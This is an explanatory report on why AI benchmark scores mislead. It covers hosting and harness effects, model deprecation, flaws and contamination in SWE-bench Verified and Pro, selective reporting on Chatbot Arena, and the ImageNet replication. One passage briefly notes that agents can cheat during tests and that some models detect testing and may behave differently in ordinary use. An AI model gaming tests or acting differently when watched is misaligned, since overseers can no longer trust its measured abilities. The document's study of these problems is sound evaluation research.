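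A model's score can depend on which company hosts it, even when the model is fixed. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, and many companies then host the same open-weight model for customers. The research organization Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts rejected requests when traffic was heavy, and others cut answers short. One host did not receive the setting for how much a model should reason, so the model did equally well on low, medium and high.

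Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer. This makes the differences larger than they would be in its published scores, which usually exclude such errors. Epoch AI also found that hosts ran established models better than new ones, so some of the faults probably disappear with time, although people most want scores for a model when it is new.

The harness matters most in tests where the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive. On GPQA-Diamond, one model scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and settings, a spread that could be due to chance because the test has so few questions.

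Most of the GPQA scores that developers reported were also close to Epoch AI's independent results. In one of the exceptions, the developer reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because testers often do not report their prompts.

### One model, two scores on the same day

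ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, September 3, 2026) reported two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came mainly from the model's memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The gap hardly depends on how much the model reasons, although the two headline scores used different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning switched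 off, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

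Neither of Astra's scores is a mistake. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. That is reasonable for a customer choosing a product, though OpenAI also benefits from the higher score. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

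Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. OpenAI presented the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the 7.8% came from the standard harness and that TNW had made the same comparison. When both models use the standard harness, the gain is about 55 points instead of 92.

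Testers control the harness, so they can publish it and reuse it next year. But a fixed harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison over time. If a developer trained a model to rely on hidden reasoning, a harness that discards that reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. If later models depend even more on features the old harness doesn't support, their scores will understate how much they have improved in ordinary use. Using a new harness for each model avoids this problem, but then nobody can tell how much of a gain came from the model rather than the harness.

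### What is lost when a company withdraws a model

The unofficial tracker Killed by OpenAI lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as withdrawn, so at least half of Chen and colleagues' comparison can no longer be rerun by outsiders. Under the schedules OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, newer models stay available for one to two and a half years.

| Model | Date of version | End of ordinary API access | Time available |
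|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |

Companies also remove settings that testers use. Chen and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.1. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed this setting from its API in October 2026, so researchers cannot use the 2023 procedure unchanged on Claude models through the updated API.

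The loss of old models harms comparisons across years more than it harms the original results. In the earlier example, an old model scored 80% on last year's test and 60% on this year's, while a new model scored 75% on this year's. If the company had withdrawn the old model before anyone wrote this year's test, nobody could have measured the 60%, and the remaining scores of 80% and 75% would suggest a decline. A tester could give the new model last year's questions, but they may have been in its training data, or it may get nearly all of them right.

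A silent update can also distort the link between the two tests. If the old model has changed and now scores 55% on the new test, the new model appears to be 20 points ahead instead of 15. Methods that place many models on a common scale can spread this risk over several links, but they still need some models with scores on both tests.

Retired models do not have to disappear for good. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies, has committed to preserving model weights for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It has already done so for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use the model and that others can request it through the API. Anthropic has not promised this for every model, because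 the cost rises roughly in line with the number it serves. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterward.

Testers may need much less than continuous public access. Running an old model for a few days each year, when new benchmarks appear, would probably cost far less than serving it to customers all the time. The strong form of the turnover argument holds only if no such arrangement could ever exist, and Opus 3 is already a small-scale counterexample. Still, outsiders cannot bring back a closed model without its owner's consent.

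### What testers can do about it

Dated versions partly solve the problem of silent updates. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept these versions available for only a few months in 2023, so the current schedules of a year or more are an improvement. The date identifies the model the company intends to provide, but outsiders cannot check that the company still runs it with the same software and settings, and testers still lose access when the company retires it.

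Testers don't need a company's permission to keep using an open-weight model. They can download it and run it on their own machines with fixed software, which they would need to do given the differences that Epoch AI found between hosts. The model then serves as a fixed reference point, roughly as boiling water did for thermometer makers. If its score on a benchmark changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. A reference model can also link an old test to a new one, but only if it can solve some of the new questions, so testers would have to add stronger reference models as their tests get harder. Reference models would not reveal whether a closed model had changed.

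Archived answers let researchers correct the scoring of a model that no longer exists. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question in its own evaluations, and its internal system links each run to the exact version of the code. In the 2023 dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor worked partly from the answers that Chen and colleagues had released. But an archive can't provide answers to new questions, so it can't link an old model to a test written later.

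Testers can also check whether an API still serves the same model by sending it the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers statistically. Suppose a tester keeps 200 multiple-choice prompts, and two runs of an unchanged model usually disagree on about 10. If this month's answers differ from last month's on 30 prompts, something has almost certainly changed. But the tester would probably miss an update that altered one answer in a hundred, because it would add only about two disagreements.

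More precise checks can detect whether a host has compressed a model's weights to save money, but Epoch AI notes that they require a correctly installed local copy and knowledge of the host's software. Outsiders have no local copy of a closed model. They can learn that its answers have changed, but cannot restore the earlier version or tell from the count alone whether its coding ability went up or down.

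Defenders of AI evaluation can also point out that biologists and economists study things that change. Biologists freeze samples of evolving bacteria and revive them years later to compare them with their descendants. AI testers have one advantage over biologists, because model weights are computer files that can be copied exactly. But biologists usually control their own samples, whereas the company that sells a closed model decides who may test its old versions. Economists can't bring back last year's market, but they can record the prices of an old product and its replacement while shops sell both. AI testers can similarly run each new test on older models before companies shut them down.

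## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test worn out by optimization

Keeping old models available would not help if the tests themselves wore out. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was released in August 2024 and became a standard part of new model announcements. Eighteen months after its release, OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too. Skeptics can cite the case as an effect of optimization pressure, although some of the faults that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark had been there from the start.

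### From bug report to coding task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a programmer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

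A model receives the text of the issue and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, as it was before the human fix. It must write a patch (a set of edits) without seeing the tests. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

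Scoring this way is quick and needs no human judge. But programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, and the benchmark uses them to score every other fix. The tests may reject a correct patch that differs from the original, or accept a wrong patch that makes a mistake the original programmer never thought of.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks, so a few unfair tests hardly mattered. By August 2024 the leading systems solved 20%, and OpenAI was using the benchmark to judge how far its models could work on their own. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one. In one task, a model had to issue a warning worded exactly as in the original fix, though the issue it was given mentioned no warning. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer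 found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of those checked, and chose 500 of the rest.

With the same harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. Scores on the two sets were therefore not directly comparable. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

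Scores then rose quickly. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems passed 50% on Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

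In about 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a working patch that used any other name failed. About 26 others tested for features that the issue didn't mention. One of these came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the task described only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

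The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked these tasks because a model often failed them, and unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the sample was bound to contain more than its share of them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full set of 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but the audit gives no reason to think that most of the benchmark is broken.

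If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a best score of 80.9% would leave little room for progress. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task from the web toolkit Django required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. Information from its training had helped the model pass a test that it probably could not have passed through coding skill alone.

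OpenAI looked for more contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

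The models had clearly memorized some tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if leaked answers explained which tasks the leading agents solved, those agents should do better on older tasks, which have been online longer. They found no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against contamination because even the newest tasks had been public since 2023, long before the leading agents appeared.

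OpenAI's audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it was unlikely to find wrong patches that passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patches. The researchers had language models write plausible but wrong patches, then write new tests to catch the ones the old tests missed. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before handing it on. The old test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed.

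The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Some of the rejected patches might be good enough in practice, since language models wrote the new tests and may have made some too strict.

### A replacement that lasted less than five months

When OpenAI dropped Verified, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects. The tasks from 11 of the projects are public. Scale AI keeps the tasks from 12 others secret, and the rest come from the private code of 18 startups. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro, but less than in Verified, and no model it tested could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

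On July 8, 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken. A separate review, with five engineers assigned to each task, found 249 broken tasks.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
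| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that people reviewed in the audit | 138 | 286 |
| Flawed tasks | About 82 (16% of the set) | 200 or 249 (27% or 34% of the set) |
| Best score cited by OpenAI | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Period of OpenAI's support | August 2024 to February 2026 | February to July 2026 |

Models can pass some broken tasks. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks in Pro, but the best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers called broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The other passes must be due to lucky guesses, memorized answers or overly strict reviewers. So nobody can correct a Pro score by simply subtracting the broken tasks.

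Pro repeated many of Verified's faults because its makers also took the tests from projects' own histories. Yu and colleagues had found in March that weak tests were about as common in a sample of Pro tasks as in Verified, even though Pro's tasks were much harder for models. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. That would address the faulty tests, which have little to do with optimization by model developers. The faults did little harm while the best models solved a third of the tasks, but they became serious when the leading models were a point or two apart near the top.

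### Why optimization pressure might be permanent

The economist Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's law is named, wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", turns this tendency into a certainty. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes both versions. Neither specifies how fast the collapse happens or what causes it.

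The case for calling the pressure structural starts with companies' motive to raise their scores by any means, which better test design doesn't remove. When a new benchmark closes off one method, companies put the same effort into raising their scores on it as soon as customers start to care about it.

This argument is right about the motive, but how much damage it does depends on the methods available. Memorized answers raise the score only on tasks the model has seen, so new tasks remove the advantage. Selective reporting is more troublesome in one respect, because it works even on secret questions no model has seen.

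Singh and colleagues documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The site let some companies test several variants in private and publish only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

Choosing the best result inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose every variant's true score is 80% and luck adds or subtracts 2 points with equal probability. A developer who tests one variant will report 80% on average. If the developer tests two and reports the better result, the reported score will be 82% unless both were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 81%. With ten variants, the average is almost exactly 82%.

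The effect of luck is often larger than that. If ten equally good variants were each tested on their own random set of 200 tasks, as in the earlier coding example, the best score would average about 84%.

Singh and colleagues confirmed the effect by submitting the same model to the Arena twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck easily explains the gap. A company could have published only the higher rating. The size of the advantage from submitting many variants is less certain. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena.

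Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the role of luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants may call for the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. One lead on a leaderboard of open models would lose its statistical support if the developer had tried three variants, while another kept its support under every correction they showed. But most leads were too small for hidden variants to matter, since 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it lacked statistical support before any correction for selection.

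Leaderboard organizers can do a lot to limit selective reporting. Singh and colleagues recommend that organizers publish every result permanently and limit each company to a few private variants, such as three at a time. Organizers can also run the tests themselves. The default view on the SWE-bench website compares all models in the same simple harness, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new set of results because they did not come from the companies themselves. A company can still run a public test many times internally before it decides which model to release.

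Developers can also raise a model's score without a matching rise in ability by training it on tasks that resemble the test, much as computer makers once tuned their compilers to do well on speed tests. Agents can also cheat during the test. Some models detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Ties at the top

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that a benchmark can stop ranking models while it still has plenty of unsolved tasks. They went down the ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. In September 2024, the top ten agents on Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. Together they could solve 91% of the tasks, so the benchmark still had solvable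 tasks that some of them failed.

The leading agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 could distinguish them. A common index of reliability was 0.99 across all 134 entries but only 0.48 among the top ten. The benchmark could still separate strong agents from weak ones. On the full SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ran from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs differed significantly.

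A model's rank on the leaderboard also depends on its harness. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied by 29.8 points across nine harnesses, more than three times the spread among the top 30 entries.

Dong and colleagues then used the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* to see how scoring errors affected the ranking. These tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches (range 10.8% to 23.2%). At the median rate, an agent that had passed 390 tasks would lose about 69, and its score would fall from 78% to about 64%.

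A ranking can hold even when scores fall sharply, as happened when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test, but on Verified the correction changed which agents were at the top. Before it, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader; afterwards, the leading group had five members. The correction also reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs whose scores had differed, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The stronger tests therefore separated the top group more clearly but gave no reason to trust the order of neighboring agents.

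### Giving credit for better solutions

Dong and colleagues blame part of the trouble on pass/fail scoring, which gives an excellent solution the same mark as one that barely passes. They tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which solutions earn points. By contest score, the top ten models fell into three tiers. When the researchers instead passed any model that matched the median human contestant, the top ten all tied, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

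Raising the passing mark did not solve the problem. When a model had to match the contest winner, the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every task. A lower mark separated the older models but left the best newer ones tied. Each mark worked for one range of ability, so a field that raised the mark would no longer be able to measure the models it had started with.

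Their remedy is graded credit. For a quantity such as speed, the score on a task is log(J/B) ÷ log(R/B), where J is the model's result, B is a baseline and R is a strong reference solution. A patch scores 0 if it fails the tests or does no better than the baseline. The score can't go above 3, so one unusual task can't dominate the average.

Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it run 4 times as fast. A model that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 16 times the original speed scores 2. Because the score is logarithmic, every doubling earns the same credit, whatever units the tester uses. On ALE-Bench, this method separated the best newer models into three tiers without giving any older model zero on every task.

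Graded credit would do little for SWE-bench. Dong and colleagues examined 30 tasks from Verified and found none whose tests measured a quantity. Most bug fixes either work or don't, and asking for a faster program instead would test a different skill. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 18 tasks did measure a quantity. In one of them, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Even where graded credit applies, it doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring separated the top ten into four tiers, while graded credit separated them into three.

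### The cost of upkeep

Secret tests, fresh tests and graded scores each deal with part of the problem. Keeping tests secret makes answers harder to memorize but prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests. OpenAI audited only the public part of Pro, so its audit cannot show whether the secret tasks have the same faults. Graded scores leave the strongest models more room to improve, but they give developers a new number to optimize.

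New tasks are the best protection against memorized answers. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that they could keep adding tasks from issues newer than a model's training data. But someone has to check each batch. Verified took about 5,100 reviews, and OpenAI supported it for 18 months. The Pro audit took another 1,430 reviews by engineers. AI agents now do some of this work, which may reduce the human labor required.

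Frequent replacement of benchmarks also makes results harder to compare over time. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, from seven developers. Only about a third of the results on agent tasks used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness as the results for the same company's previous flagship. Some of these details can differ even when the benchmark's name stays the same. Epoch AI says that its *SWE-bench Verified* scores come from 484 of the 500 tasks and that it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026.

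Linking can repair some of these breaks with a modest number of extra runs. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" half, and found that running three reference agents on both halves linked them almost as accurately as running every old model. The method requires keeping those three agents, the baseline and the reference solutions available.

None of these measures ends the pressure to optimize, so testers will have to keep paying for them. But that pressure is far from proof that developers can always raise a score without raising ability. Memorized answers don't help on new tasks, and the advantage from selective reporting shrinks as tests get longer. With 2,000 tasks instead of 200, the highest score among ten equally capable variants would average about 81.4% instead of 84%.

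The rise in scores on Verified probably reflects some real progress too. Under the stricter tests, the agent that had led the leaderboard still solved 62.2% of the tasks, while GPT-4o had solved 33.2% under the original tests. Memorized fixes could account for part of that gain, since a correct fix recalled from memory also passes strict tests. Testing both systems on new tasks would be fairer, but this is possible only while GPT-4o remains available.

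## The ImageNet replication: scores fell but the ranking held

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested old and new image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, on new test sets. They built these sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years, using test images that anyone could download.

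### How the team rebuilt the tests

The team tried to repeat the original makers' process. For ImageNet, they collected candidate images from the photo site Flickr, as the makers had, and considered only those uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, selected the images that showed a given object from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also contained images from the original test, so the team could measure how often workers selected those and choose new images with similar selection rates. The new set had ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labelers, and the new set had 2,000 images.

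The team then tested models from about a decade of research. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
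| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The falls were large by the standards of the field. If a model gets five guesses per image, the best one fell from 96% to 90%, about the score that won the ImageNet competition five years earlier. Yet the ranking hardly changed. The ImageNet results lay close to a straight line:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%. The slope was steeper on CIFAR-10, where each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one.

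### Why simple overfitting does not explain the fall

Chance cannot explain drops this large, because a test of 10,000 images measures a model's accuracy to within about one point. Many people would have blamed overfitting, since researchers had spent years tuning their models to do well on the same test images.

Each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one, whose images nobody had seen. If repeated adjustment to the old test were the main cause of the drop in scores, the newest models had been through the most rounds of it, so their lead over older models should have shrunk or disappeared.

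Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder for the models, and they offer a simple mathematical model to show how this could produce such a pattern. Each classifier has a skill *s*, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the classifier's score is

Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

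where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A harder test has a higher *μ*, which lowers every score but leaves the classifiers in order of skill. It also spreads out scores that had been bunched near the top, so harder images alone can give a slope above 1.

The table allows a rough check of whether the newer model overfitted more than the older one. If the new test is harder but its images vary in difficulty as much as before, AlexNet's fall from 56.5% to 44.0% implies that PNASNet should fall from 82.9% to about 74%. It actually fell to 72%, so PNASNet probably didn't overfit much more than AlexNet. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the data would still fit overfitting that affected every model about equally.

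They also showed how much the level of the scores depends on which images are chosen. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photos and removed wrongly labeled images from each. Scores fell by an average of 11.8 points on the version that matched the original selection rates and by 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had selected. They rose by 2.1 points on the images workers selected most often. The 14-point difference between the first and last versions is about as large as the range of scores among the leading type of classifier after AlexNet.

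### The ranking also survived different labels and different pictures

Correcting a test's labels can change scores about as much as replacing its images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers tend to get wrong. According to a later relabeling, about a third of the labels in the part taken from ImageNet were wrong. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. The order of 103 models barely changed. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.95, so about 97 or 98 of every 100 pairs kept their order.

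The top of the ranking is less secure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on ImageNet's original labels with their scores on a more careful set of labels. The two sets of scores were closely related among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the best. Some of the best models matched the careful labels more often than the original labels did, so the original labels cannot reliably rank those models.

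Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, full of noisy images from the web. They retrained six important classifier designs on it from scratch. The scores were very different from those on ImageNet, but the designs came out in the same order, with similar gains from one to the next. Recht and colleagues had already shown that trained models keep their ranking on new images similar to ImageNet's. ImageNot suggests that, at least for these six designs, the ranking also holds when the models are retrained on very different images.

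In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine-learning benchmarks. His evidence comes from the years when ImageNet dominated the field.

### Why a public test did less damage than theory predicted

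Statistics textbooks tell researchers to hold back the test data and use it only once, because reusing it can raise scores without any gain in ability. As an extreme example, suppose a test has 50,000 yes/no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set would score only about 50.7%. But if the person reversed every set that scored below 50% and then took a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question, the result would score about 54.5% on this test and still only 50% on new questions. More submissions would raise the score on this test further.

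ImageNet researchers used their test set far more than 1,000 times, so the theory allowed for a lot of overfitting. Recht and colleagues give two possible reasons why there was little. One is that researchers may have unintentionally followed a rule like the Ladder's, because they mostly built on methods that clearly beat the record. The Ladder is a scoring method that Avrim Blum and Hardt designed for competitions. It announces a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, so competitors don't get the small clues that the voting trick needs.

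The other possibility is that researchers could produce only a limited range of answers. They trained their models by similar methods on a fixed set of training images and discarded any that did badly on those images. Few of the remaining models will do much better on the test images than on similar new ones. The leading classifiers on CIFAR-10 made many of the same mistakes, which suggests they were fairly alike. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favor one explanation over the other.

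The case refutes a strong version of the argument from optimization pressure, since a famous public test still ranked models reliably after nearly a decade of competition. But both explanations depend on how people built image classifiers, and companies build language models differently.

### Language models prepare unequally for the test

Most ImageNet models trained on the same images, but the training text of language models differs from company to company, and outsiders usually cannot inspect it. One language model may have had far more training on a type of question than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who beats a better one by cramming for the exam.

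In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark when training a model, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. Unlike contamination, it does not involve the test's own questions, and the paper does not treat it as cheating.

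The study compared 56 language models on MMLU and on the math benchmark GSM8K. For the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored well above older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems to prepare for GSM8K. The newer models' lead nearly vanished, and what remained was not statistically significant.

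To test this explanation, the researchers tried to create the same lead artificially. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice material and compared them with the unchanged originals. Then they trained both groups further.

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, at equal computing power | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same comparison after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
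| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same comparison after both groups practiced | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned a format more than they had memorized answers. On the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually check which of four answers a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options. Tested this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers showed the four options, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead on the same questions.

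Newer models may still have been better, because the comparison held computing power equal, and models trained with more of it still scored higher after practice. Unlike an ordinary test, a test after equal practice shows how well a model can do once someone has prepared it for a task, which is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune it. Someone who wants to use a model without fine-tuning it may reasonably prefer the one that has already practiced.

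Giving models equal practice before a test also makes their rankings more consistent across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first fine-tuning each model for the benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, which is close to the one-skill model that Recht and colleagues used to explain why rankings hold.

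These results come from fairly small models of at most 14 billion parameters, or weights. The study also required benchmarks to have at least 1,000 training examples, and it excluded six where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to help many of the models. The method may not work as well for long agent tasks, which rarely come with so much training data. Fine-tuning a model also requires access to its weights or its owner's cooperation.

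### A weak model can change who leads

Language-model testers often combine results from many tasks into one ranking, which creates another problem. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models A and B by their average rank over three tasks. Then someone adds model C, which is much weaker on two of the tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
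| A | 85% | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| B | 80% | 75% | 66% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 40% | 35% | 63% | – | 2.67 |

A led before C was added, and now A and B tie. C ranks between them on Task 3, which moves A from second to third there but doesn't change either model's rank on the other tasks. If someone adds another model just like C, A's average rank becomes 2.00 and B takes the lead with 1.67, even though both models and their scores are the same as before.

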